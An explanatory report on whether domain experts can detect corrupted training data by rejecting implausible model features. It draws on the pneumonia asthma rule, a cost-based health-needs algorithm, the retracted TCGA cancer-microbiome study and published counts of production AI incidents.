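# Can domain experts detect corrupted training data by rejecting implausible features?

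## What is a feature veto, and what counts as corrupted training data?

A machine learning model learns patterns from past records. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients will fall ill can use the files of thousands of earlier patients to build a model that connects what the hospital knew about each person with what happened to them later. If the files are wrong, or mean something other than what the model's builders think, the model learns the resulting false patterns just as readily. Builders usually test the model on records they held back, but this often misses the problem because those records normally come from the same source and have the same faults. A bad model can therefore get a very good score.

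One proposed safeguard is to show the patterns a model has learned to a domain expert, such as a nurse or a microbiologist, who knows the subject of the data but doesn't specialize in machine learning. A microbiologist needs no training in statistics to be suspicious of a model that predicts human cancer from a microbe that lives in the sea. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Why Should I Trust You?*. People usually know something about the field, and they can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a program sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the held-out posts right. Its reasons included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99%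 of those were in the atheism class.

### The basic terms

Suppose a clinic wants to find people who have high blood pressure (hypertension) but don't know it. It trains a model on data from six patients, all invented for this example. A real project would use thousands.

| Patient | Age | Body-mass index | Takes a blood-pressure drug | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 29 | yes | yes |
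| B | 64 | 31 | yes | yes |
| C | 58 | 24 | no | no |
| D | 45 | 33 | no | no |
| E | 39 | 22 | yes | yes |
| F | 67 | 27 | no | no |

Age, body-mass index and drug use are *features*, the model's inputs. The last column is the *label*, the recorded answer the model learns to predict. *Feature reliance* is how much, and in which direction, the model's output depends on a feature. Here drug use matches the label in all six rows and the other features do not, so a model that relies on drug use alone predicts all six labels correctly.

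A nurse would see at once that patients take the drug because a doctor has already diagnosed them. The undiagnosed people the clinic hopes to find don't take it, so the model would classify them all as healthy. The nurse's objection is a *feature veto*, an expert's judgement that a model should not rely on a feature in the way it does, which leads the builders to investigate the feature or remove it. Experts can also get this wrong. A nurse who rejected body-mass index because thin people also get hypertension would be making a *false veto*, since the link between body-mass index and hypertension is real and useful.

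In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe a real counterpart to the drug column, a published study that used anti-hypertensive drugs as a feature for predicting hypertension. They sort the errors in their survey into detailed types but give no subtypes for features like this one, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular field.

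### How an expert sees what a model relies on

Nobody can tell which features a large model relies on by looking at the raw numbers inside it, so builders show the reliance in a display. Four types of display are common, and they differ in what an expert can notice.

An *importance ranking* lists features from most to least influential. One way to compute it is to remove each feature in turn and measure how much the model's AUC falls. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Rankings work well for long lists of features, but a ranking by lost AUC doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. For example, asthma can rank near the top in a model of pneumonia deaths whether the model treats it as a danger or a protection.

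An *if-then rule* gives the direction of a feature's effect in a form anyone can read, such as "if the patient has asthma, then the risk of death is lower."

A *risk curve* plots one feature along the bottom and its contribution to predicted risk up the side. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a pneumonia model almost entirely out of such curves. Its core is a sum:

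log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. (Their full model adds ten terms for pairs of features.) If the baseline risk is 10%, a curve that contributes 1 raises the prediction to about 23%. Because the contributions add up, an expert can inspect, redraw or delete one curve without changing the rest of the model.

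The curve for heart rate looked odd. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates but completely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently whoever compiled the data had treated all those patients as normal and entered a zero instead of their actual rate. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients.

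A *heat map* does a similar job for images by coloring the parts that contributed most to the output. Methods that compute such scores are called *feature attribution* methods. Ribeiro and colleagues' method grays out random patches of the image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that detects knee arthritis from the hospital's tag on the X-ray. Such a tag is a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

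### Bad data and wrong objectives

*Corrupted training data* are data whose values, labels or composition do not mean what the model's builders think. The term covers three kinds of fault, all of which could occur in the clinic's table.

*Leakage* is information in training or testing that will not be available, or not in that form, when someone uses the model. The drug column is leakage even though every entry in it is true. (Some kinds of leakage come from the way builders divide records between training and testing, and involve no odd feature at all.)

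A *label error* is a recorded answer that is wrong by the task's own definition, whatever the cause. For example, patient F may have hypertension but be recorded as not having it, either because a clerk ticked the wrong box or because the clerk correctly copied a wrong reading from a faulty blood-pressure cuff.

A *pipeline bug* is a fault in the code or systems that collect, transform or deliver data, or that train and serve the model. For example, if a script shifts the age column down by one row, each patient gets the age from the row above. The heart-rate zeros are a borderline case, because builders who know the convention can work around it, but others may mistake the zeros for measurements.

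In *objective misspecification*, the builders train the model to pursue a target that differs from what they want, which can happen even when every record is correct. For example, if the clinic wants to prevent strokes, a model trained to predict hypertension diagnoses has the wrong target even if every diagnosis is accurate.

To tell whether the data or the objective is at fault, we can imagine repairing every record, label and line of code while the model goes on predicting the same quantity. The data are at fault if the failure would disappear, the objective if it would remain, and both if it would shrink. Repair has to include removing information that the model will not have in use. Otherwise the drug column, with its six true entries, would not count as corrupted.

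The closest published support for drawing the line here is Tal (2023), *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. Tal, a philosopher of science, distinguishes between what the labels actually reflect, what their designers intend them to reflect, and what decision makers want to know. Repairing the data brings the actual labels into line with the intended ones, but it does not close a gap between the intended labels and the decision makers' question. Tal calls this gap target specification bias, and it persists even when the labels reflect medical reality perfectly.

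### The asthma rule

The rule about asthma came from a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Another, less accurate system produced if-then rules. It learned from the project's data that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

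Caruana, who trained the neural networks, later described what happened next in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, written for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule", he wrote. The modelers raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

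The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have fixed the asthma problem but worried about what else the networks had learned that they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have got more aggressive care, and the networks might have learned to score pregnancy as protective. The worry was reasonable, because when Caruana and colleagues trained their curve-based model on data from the same project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death, and they suspected that more aggressive care was the cause there too.

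By the repair test, this was objective misspecification rather than a data fault, because the data contained nothing to repair. Tal points out that there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. The labels recorded who died under the care that each patient in fact received, while the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. To collect labels for that directly, a hospital would have had to withhold the extra care from asthmatics. Adding a column for treatment would not settle whom to admit unless the builders also changed the question from "who dies?" to "who would die under ordinary care?". This holds even if one calls the data incomplete because treatment was a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, or otherwise distorts the link between them, and that often goes unrecorded.

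The feature veto was correct here and quite possibly saved lives, but it didn't reveal corrupted data, because the records were sound. An expert who finds a feature absurd knows that something is wrong, but still has to find out whether the fault lies in the data or in the question the data was used to answer.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the health-needs case, an expert would have found little to object to. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that picks out patients for extra care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Such programs score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and at that percentile Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients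 had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to predict health needs but trained the program on total medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include barriers to getting care. The program therefore rated them as healthier. It did predict spending accurately, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

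A reviewer would have seen age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race, which the developers had left out. Sicker people do take more medicines and have larger medical bills, so a doctor reading the list would have no obvious reason to reject any feature. Doctors did have a chance to correct the result, because they decided whether to enroll many of the patients below the automatic threshold. The patients who ended up in the program were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. This is only indirect evidence about vetoes, because the doctors were judging patients and not features.

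The repair test has the same result here as in the asthma case. Correcting every bill would help the program predict spending a little better, but it wouldn't help it predict need. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced spending with an index that combined health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84%. They describe this as changing the data, "specifically, the labels we give it", which is reasonable in ordinary speech. In this report, however, a label error is a wrong answer to the task as defined. The spending figures were not label errors, because they were accurate even though spending was the wrong thing to predict.

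### The argument in four premises

If experts are to catch corrupted data by rejecting implausible features, four things have to be true:

1. The corruption changes which features the model relies on, or how.
2. The change is visible in what the expert is looking at.
3. The expert finds it implausible.
4. Someone follows up the objection and traces it to its cause.

Corrupted data may not change which features a model relies on. If clerks mistype labels at random, for example, the model may get worse at everything without relying on anything strange. Even when reliance does change, experts may not see it. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, for hospital readmissions, on 3,956 features, which would give an expert too many curves to read. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that highlighting patches of an image can't explain a model that calls any sepia-toned picture "retro", because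 the tone covers the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues report similar trouble with blurred backgrounds.

Implausibility is also hard to judge, because experts are good at finding explanations. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement at around 65 might change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they seek care. They found a further jump at 86 harder to explain and thought it might be an artifact. The retirement explanation may well be right, but an expert could offer the same kind of explanation for a jump caused by a bug.

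Reviewers catch a fault only if all four premises hold for it, so the share of faults they catch is the product of the rates at which each premise holds, given that the earlier ones do. If each rate is 80%, reviewers catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of faults and miss the rest.

The chain also doesn't count the sound features that experts reject. Even the asthma feature may be partly sound. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a cohort study of people with severe sepsis, found that those with stable asthma died within 28 days at about two thirds the rate of those without it, after adjustment for other differences (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). These patients were already critically ill, so the result doesn't show which pneumonia patients a hospital can safely send home. But it leaves open the possibility that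 some of the asthma pattern was real biology, which a veto would discard along with the effect of the extra care.

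## How did out-of-place microbes expose a corrupted cancer dataset?

In 2023, rejecting implausible features exposed corrupted data in a prominent study of microbes and cancer. Some microbes do cause cancer. Human papillomavirus causes cervical cancer, for example, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach cancer. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) made the much broader claim that 32 of 33 cancer types had their own microbial signatures. The researchers had searched for traces of microbes in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumors, blood and healthy tissue.

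The features were counts for 1,993 microbial genera (groups of closely related species), and the label was the type of cancer. For each cancer, Poore and colleagues trained a classifier to tell it from all the others, and most of these classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate. If the result was right, doctors might one day detect many cancers from microbial DNA in the blood. According to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, the study was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

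High accuracy is easy to reach here because each cancer is rare in the dataset. Only 79 samples were adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a program that always answered "no" would be more than 99% accurate without finding a single tumor. The adrenal classifier found 96% of the adrenal tumors, and 71% of the samples it flagged were adrenal tumors.

### The odd features

In *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) looked up the habitats of the organisms ranked highest in the importance rankings that Poore and colleagues had put online.

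| Cancer | Top-ranked genus | Where it normally occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenal | Hepandensovirus | crustaceans |
| Bladder | Leucothrix | seaweed |
| Eye (uveal melanoma) | Thalassomonas | diseased coral |
| Cervical | Velarivirus | grapevines |
| Colon | Tritimovirus | cereals |
| Prostate | Ignicoccus | hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |

These rankings came from the version of the data that Poore and colleagues had cleaned most strictly. The adrenal classifier gave Hepandensovirus an importance score of 9,431, almost ten times that of the next feature.

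The liver cancer classifier looked much more sensible because its top feature was Orthohepadnavirus, the genus of the hepatitis B virus, which is a known cause of liver cancer. Yet only 40% of the samples it flagged were liver cancers. A reviewer who went by the feature names alone would have approved this classifier and rejected the adrenal one. The adrenal classifier had better test results, but they turned out to be no reason to trust it.

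### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Two months later, a larger group that included the letter's three writers started from the raw sequences and traced the problem to two separate faults (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*).

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads, and in a tumor sample nearly all of them are human. Poore and colleagues searched for microbes among the reads that the TCGA project had failed to match to a reference human genome. But many human reads also fail to match, for instance because the reference genome of the time had gaps. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancers with a newer, complete human genome and found that 1.4 to 3.3 million reads per sample were human.

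Poore and colleagues then ran those human reads through Kraken, a program that assigns a read to an organism when it finds an exact match of at least 31 DNA letters. Their database held 59,974 microbial genomes. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, and thousands of public drafts contain fragments of human DNA labeled as bacterial. If a human read matched one of these fragments, Kraken counted it as bacterial, because the database had no human genome for it to match instead.

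The original data listed 327,985 reads of the bacterium Streptococcus in one bladder tumor, but Gihawi and colleagues found only one read in the same tumor. To confirm the cause of the discrepancy, they built a database from all 10,270 Streptococcus genomes that were public in 2016, including drafts, and compared the tumor's reads against it. This produced 1,434,287 matches, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the count fell to 10,792.

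Among entries with at least ten reads, the fault made the original count at least ten times too high in 98.5% of entries for bladder cancer, 97.9% for breast cancer and 92.9% for head and neck cancer.

A microbiologist reading a list of features would probably have missed this fault. The three most abundant genera in the bladder data were Streptococcus, Mycobacterium and Staphylococcus, which all include familiar human germs. The name Streptococcus would have looked plausible even though its average count was about 16,000 times too high.

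### Signals made out of zeros

The second fault arose when Poore and colleagues normalized the counts. TCGA samples came from several sequencing centers, whose equipment and methods affect the data differently, and normalization is supposed to remove those differences. The team first used Voom, which was designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism, where most genes are at least slightly active. Voom converts a count of zero into a nonzero number. The team then used SNM, which shifts the numbers to compensate for technical factors such as the sequencing center.

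Suppose that one center handles mostly adrenal tumors and another handles everything else. The correction might turn a zero from the first center into 3.08 and a zero from the second into 3.09. Neither sample contains the microbe, but a classifier can now separate adrenal tumors from the rest by looking for 3.08.

In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads of Hepandensovirus, and the remaining sample had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumors had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A cut-off at that value therefore identifies 90% of the adrenal tumors and wrongly includes only about 0.4% of all samples, even though none of the adrenal tumors contained the virus.

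In an earlier reply, Poore and colleagues argued that a difference of 0.006 in the normalized values was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that a small difference was enough for the learning algorithm, because it can put a cut-off anywhere. The training procedure also copied the rare adrenal samples up to 230 times to balance them against the rest, which increased the algorithm's exposure to the artificial value.

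This is leakage, because the features carried information about the label that would not be there for a new patient. It is less certain how that information got in. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer pointed out that sequencing center and cancer type were closely linked in TCGA, so a correction for one could easily carry information about the other. The larger group wrote that they did not know exactly where the normalization had gone wrong. In a comment under Retraction Watch's article, Aaron Thomason suggested a more ordinary pipeline bug, writing that the published code marked 191 uninformative microbes for removal but that 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, stayed in the data.

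### The all-zero test

A few strange features could be isolated accidents, so Gihawi and colleagues tested whether the normalization alone could produce accurate classifiers. They selected rare genera and dropped every sample with even one read from any of them. This left a table of 16,567 samples and 170 genera in which every entry was zero. No classifier can learn anything from this table, because all its rows are identical.

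They then replaced each zero with the value that the normalization had assigned to it. The final table had a row for each of the 12,803 primary tumor samples and a column for each of the 66 genera, out of 170, in the most strictly cleaned dataset. They ran the original study's code on this table.

The classifiers performed very well across 32 cancer types, with a median sensitivity (the share of the target cancer that a classifier detects) of 0.94 and a median specificity (the share of other cancers that it correctly excludes) of 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the AUC matched or exceeded that of the original study.

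Human contamination can't explain this result, since the table contained no reads of any kind. The test shows that the original classifiers could have scored about as well without any microbes. It doesn't prove that they got all their accuracy from the artifact, because their data also included genera with real counts.

This may also explain why the top features were so strange. In a genus that occurs in human tissue, real variation between patients partly hides the artificial values. A shrimp virus has only zeros in the raw data, so after normalization its column is almost entirely artifact and probably gives the classifier a cleaner signal. If so, the experts were lucky that this kind of fault pushed the least plausible names to the top of the list.

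### What the alarm did and did not do

Gihawi and colleagues wrote that the odd genera raised questions about plausibility but were "not a fatal flaw" by themselves. The genera led them to look more closely, but to prove the data were corrupted they needed the raw and normalized counts, the original code, and the sequences of 1,255 samples, which they downloaded and reprocessed. They could do this because Poore and colleagues had shared their data and code unusually openly.

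The first diagnosis was also only partly right. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer thought the nonsensical genera appeared mainly because the software had misclassified human reads or other contamination as microbes, although they also suspected the normalization. Misclassification doesn't explain the most striking feature, Hepandensovirus, because almost no reads were assigned to it.

The critics were computational biologists, and one of their laboratories had developed Kraken, so the case is weak evidence about what a microbiologist without such training could do. That microbiologist could certainly have noticed the shrimp virus, but would have needed help to trace the problem to the normalization. Three of the critics were also co-inventors on a patent application for bacterial markers of prostate cancer, so both sides had some commercial interest in the subject.

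Researchers reused the data in more than a dozen studies before the retraction, and some published results containing out-of-place microbes instead of rejecting the data. For example, one model of breast cancer survival included Methanothermus, a microbe from hot deep-sea vents, and a study of breast tumors in Asian, Black and white women highlighted microbes that live in extreme environments.

*Nature* retracted the original paper on June 26, 2024, more than four years after publication, when it had 610 citations. The notice said that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) withdrew a later study that had used the data to predict cancer survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results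 with an updated method.

### The authors' defense

Rob Knight, who led the original work, said that the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues had published their detailed defense, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), a few months before the retraction. They argued that cancer type was never an input to the normalization. They also trained new classifiers separately within each sequencing center, some on raw counts and others on normalized counts. Both sets of classifiers were equally accurate and relied on similar features, which the researchers took as evidence that normalization had not created the signal.

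Checking one center at a time is reasonable, but if the artifact came mainly from differences between centers, this check removes it. The check then can't show whether the artifact drove the published classifiers, which pooled all the centers. Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that centers and hospitals had an uneven mix of cancers and that the correction could in theory have passed on information about cancer type, but they consider the practical effect minimal.

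They found human sequences contaminating only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, about 1%. Removing every affected genus made no clear difference to the classifiers. They also objected that the critics had used a human genome reference that did not exist in 2020. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the old counts correct.

The 1% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual contaminants are stretches of DNA that occur in very many copies across the human genome. A bacterial genome containing just one of them can attract hundreds of thousands of human reads from a single sample. The removal experiment is stronger evidence, but it may have missed some contaminated genomes. In a second database from the original study, a more sensitive tool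 built by Sepich-Poore and colleagues found 229 contaminated genomes, while the first tool had found 114.

Their most important argument is a reanalysis of TCGA from scratch. They removed human reads much more thoroughly, cleaned the database, and kept only bacteria and fungi with known links to humans, along with some viruses. The resulting classifiers could still tell cancer types apart, with an average AUC of 0.95 for pairs of cancers.

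### Where the dispute stands

Most newer evidence suggests that not every cancer has a distinct microbiome. Ge and colleagues, who include several of the original critics, examined 5,734 TCGA samples from 25 cancers and found that half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found known cancer viruses, such as papillomavirus in most cervical tumors, but no evidence of a microbial community in any cancer type. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) used separate English data on 8,908 patients with 22 cancers and found clearly distinct microbes only in colorectal tumors.

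*Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance*, published in 2026, compared the retracted method's results with those of an independent laboratory technique for identifying bacteria in oral tumors and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). Another way of analyzing the TCGA sequences had a correlation of 0.73 with the laboratory results.

The original team also has some recent support. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer datasets from the two sides. For about 20 of 24 cancers, a cancer's two microbial profiles resembled each other more than they resembled those of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological. But both datasets come from the same TCGA sequences, so contamination in a hospital or sequencing center could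 produce the same agreement. A September 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, calls the question unresolved for tissues that contain very few microbes.

Ma and colleagues also compared both datasets with clinical test results from the same patients. Both were good at detecting papillomavirus but poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. A microbiologist would expect to see these two organisms in those cancers, and so could not have told from a list of features that the measurements were unreliable.

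## How often do deployed models fail because of data rather than a wrong objective?

Bad data caused the failure in the cancer study, but a wrong objective caused the failures in the pneumonia and health-needs cases. Three well-known cases can't show which cause is more common. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to pay specialists to review features, because they will seldom find bad data if it rarely causes deployed models to fail.

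Nobody has a good figure. Researchers have counted outages at Google and Microsoft, harms reported in the news, and engineers' explanations for failed projects, but none of these counts separates failures caused by bad data from those caused by a wrong objective. They show that large AI services often break for ordinary engineering reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

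*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a system that collects data, repeatedly trains models on it, and deploys each new version. They asked whether each outage was a machine learning problem, and whether it arose because the system is distributed across many computers that have to stay coordinated. Most of the outages were not centered on machine learning and had more to do with the system being distributed.

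The official summary of their talk gives no counts, but later accounts do. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a set of lecture notes for a Stanford course, counts 96 failures, 60 of which (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon, another Google engineer, describes 30% of the failures as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems" in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*. The 30% is slightly lower than the lecture notes imply, since their count leaves 36 failures (37.5%) directly related to machine learning. Perhaps some failures involved machine learning without being inherent to it.

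The 96 failures include at least 60 that were not specific to machine learning, but some of these still involved data. One example in the lecture notes is a pipeline that joined data from several sources incorrectly. A join like that can corrupt the training data by giving one patient another's blood-pressure reading, even though an ordinary software engineer could find and fix the bug. The same notes list other data collection and processing problems as specific to machine learning. Data faults therefore fall into both categories, and the published counts don't give their total.

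The Google record is also unlikely to include cases of a wrong objective, because it logs outages and a model with the wrong objective can keep working well. The health-needs program predicted spending accurately, so there would have been no reason to log it as an outage.

In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) said that once a model is stable, drops in output quality often come from a shortage of computing resources, a stalled pipeline or a wrong setting in the serving system, which runs the finished model for users. Sometimes the cause lies outside the system. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021) tells an invented story about an online yarn shop whose customers complain of "weird" search results while revenue falls. The engineers suspect the model, but warm weather has moved demand toward lightweight yarns and the shop's best supplier of them has run out, so the model can't recommend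 what people want. A knitter would be right to find the results odd, even though the model and its training data are sound.

### Faults in serving language models

Microsoft has published incident counts for its language-model services, and these counts concern serving the models much more than training them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that had a detailed account of the root cause.

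Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors and network failures, caused 27.2% of these incidents. Configuration errors caused 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, and operator mistakes 12.7%. These categories cover all the incidents, and none is for bad training data or a wrong objective. The closest is a subgroup of the code bugs, 6.7% of all incidents, in which software failed to check the data that a model needed. In one case, a customer uploaded a badly formatted file for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the system accepted it and passed it on.

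In 14.5% of the incidents, the service ran without an error but gave a bad answer, or its filter blocked or allowed the wrong content. A bad answer doesn't necessarily come from bad training data. Chen and colleagues note that a faulty processor can make a model produce gibberish.

A later study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), also has no training category. It classified all 156 high-severity incidents in a Microsoft serving system between April and June 2025. The inference engine, which runs the trained model on users' requests, accounted for 94 (60%), mostly because requests took too long or the machines ran out of resources. Infrastructure accounted for 31, model configuration for 25 and operations for 6. Most configuration failures involved missing or wrong headers, the information that accompanies a request.

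A review of features could have prevented few if any of these 156 incidents, because the reviewer sees what a model learned in training and these faults arose afterward. Suppose a hospital trains a dosing model on weights in kilograms, and a later software update starts sending it weights in pounds. The model will recommend doses that are far too high. A pharmacist who checked how the model relates dose to body weight would find nothing wrong, because it learned the right relationship. Anthropic's September 2025 report describes three infrastructure bugs that also arose after training and made its Claude models' answers worse. An expert could notice the bad answers, but a list of what the model had learned would not help explain them.

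### Harms in the news

Public databases cover a much wider range of systems. The AI Incident Database is the largest of those that researchers have classified by cause. Members of the public submit reports of alleged harms and near-harms, which editors review. The database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) labeled 874 of its incidents for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Their categories were the concerns that 16 developers had raised in interviews about what could go wrong with AI software, and they gave each incident as many labels as seemed to apply. Problems with fine-tuning data appeared in 66 incidents (7.6%), problems with the storage and handling of data in 27 (3.1%), and problems with pre-training data, the much larger body of material a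 model first learns from, in 4 (0.5%). If no incident had more than one of these three labels, data played a part in 97 incidents, or 11.1%.

The true share of failures caused by data is probably higher than the database shows. The most common label, applied to 50.3% of the incidents, was poor reliability or robustness, which describes what happened but not why. A self-driving car that runs a red light is unreliable whether someone mislabeled its training images, a sensor failed, or its designers rewarded speed too heavily. Gao and colleagues say that data faults are underreported in the database because it records what users experience. Of 86 developers who answered a survey, 97% rated the content of fine-tuning data as a very or extremely important concern, and 96% said the same of pre-training data.

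The categories also don't match the definition of corrupted data used here. The developers mostly used "data problems" to mean biased, offensive or private material. A private photograph in a training set may be a serious violation even if its label is correct, and thousands of wrong labels might never produce anything a journalist would call a data problem.

People outside the company usually can't determine why a deployed model failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, devised a method for classifying AI incidents by technical cause. They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so their method relies on experts to infer which causes are possible or likely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect much better information about their own systems but have little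 incentive to share it.

### Incidents that workers' preferences might explain

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting wrong objectives. The researchers surveyed 202 workers about the traits they would want in an AI system for particular tasks, such as being practical rather than imaginative. They then had GPT-5, a language model, read news reports about incidents from the same database. For each task, it judged whether the AI had shown the trait workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. By this measure, unwanted traits caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents (83.6%).

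Two researchers checked the model's judgements on 100 incidents and agreed with them closely, but the traits don't show why a system failed. The most frequent mismatch, in 58.8% of the affected tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any error, including one caused by mislabeled data, makes a system less precise than its users want. The 83.6% therefore includes systems that disappointed their users for any reason.

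De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 73.6% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, although their counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5%. They inferred those choices mainly from a survey of 197 developers rather than from design records for the systems involved. A surveyed developer who prefers fast systems to explainable ones didn't necessarily build any of the systems that failed.

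One of their cases does look like a wrong objective. Amazon's automated system for managing Flex delivery drivers decided whom to dismiss largely by punctuality, and it penalized drivers for delays due to traffic, weather and difficult routes. The dismissals would have been unfair even if every recorded delivery time had been correct, because the system identified late drivers instead of the bad ones Amazon presumably wanted to find.

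### Why projects fail

Engineers and data scientists cite a misunderstood problem more often than bad data when explaining why AI projects fail. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, researchers interviewed 65 of them, each with at least five years' experience building models. TechSpot reported that the most common cause was that the people commissioning a project misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem AI had to solve. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* attributes this to managers lacking detailed technical skills and data scientists lacking the full business context, so the team can end up with a model that is "just enough off point to be useless."

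This is close to objective misspecification, but the category also includes managers who expect more from the technology than it can do. It overlaps with bad data too, because RAND treats data problems separately but includes in its list of leadership failures that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring their organization's data. Engineers may also remember a manager's confused instructions more readily than their own mistakes with data. Still, these are experienced people describing projects from the inside, and their answers are some evidence that wrong objectives are common.

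### The counts side by side

| Source | Population | Unit counted | Share due to data or pipeline | Share due to objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood | One large Google pipeline, almost 15 years | 96 outages | Not separated; 62.5% not directly related to machine learning, including some data faults | Not counted |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft generative AI services, 2020 to 2024 | Severe incidents (number withheld) | No training-data category; 6.7% involved code that failed to check data | Not counted |
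| Ranganathan and colleagues | A Microsoft serving system, April to June 2025 | 156 severe incidents | No training-data category | Not counted |
| Gao and colleagues | AI Incident Database, to January 2025 | 874 reported incidents | At most 11.1% with a data label | Not counted |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Workplace incidents from the same database | 214 reported incidents | Not counted | Not separated; 83.6% involved traits that workers did not want |
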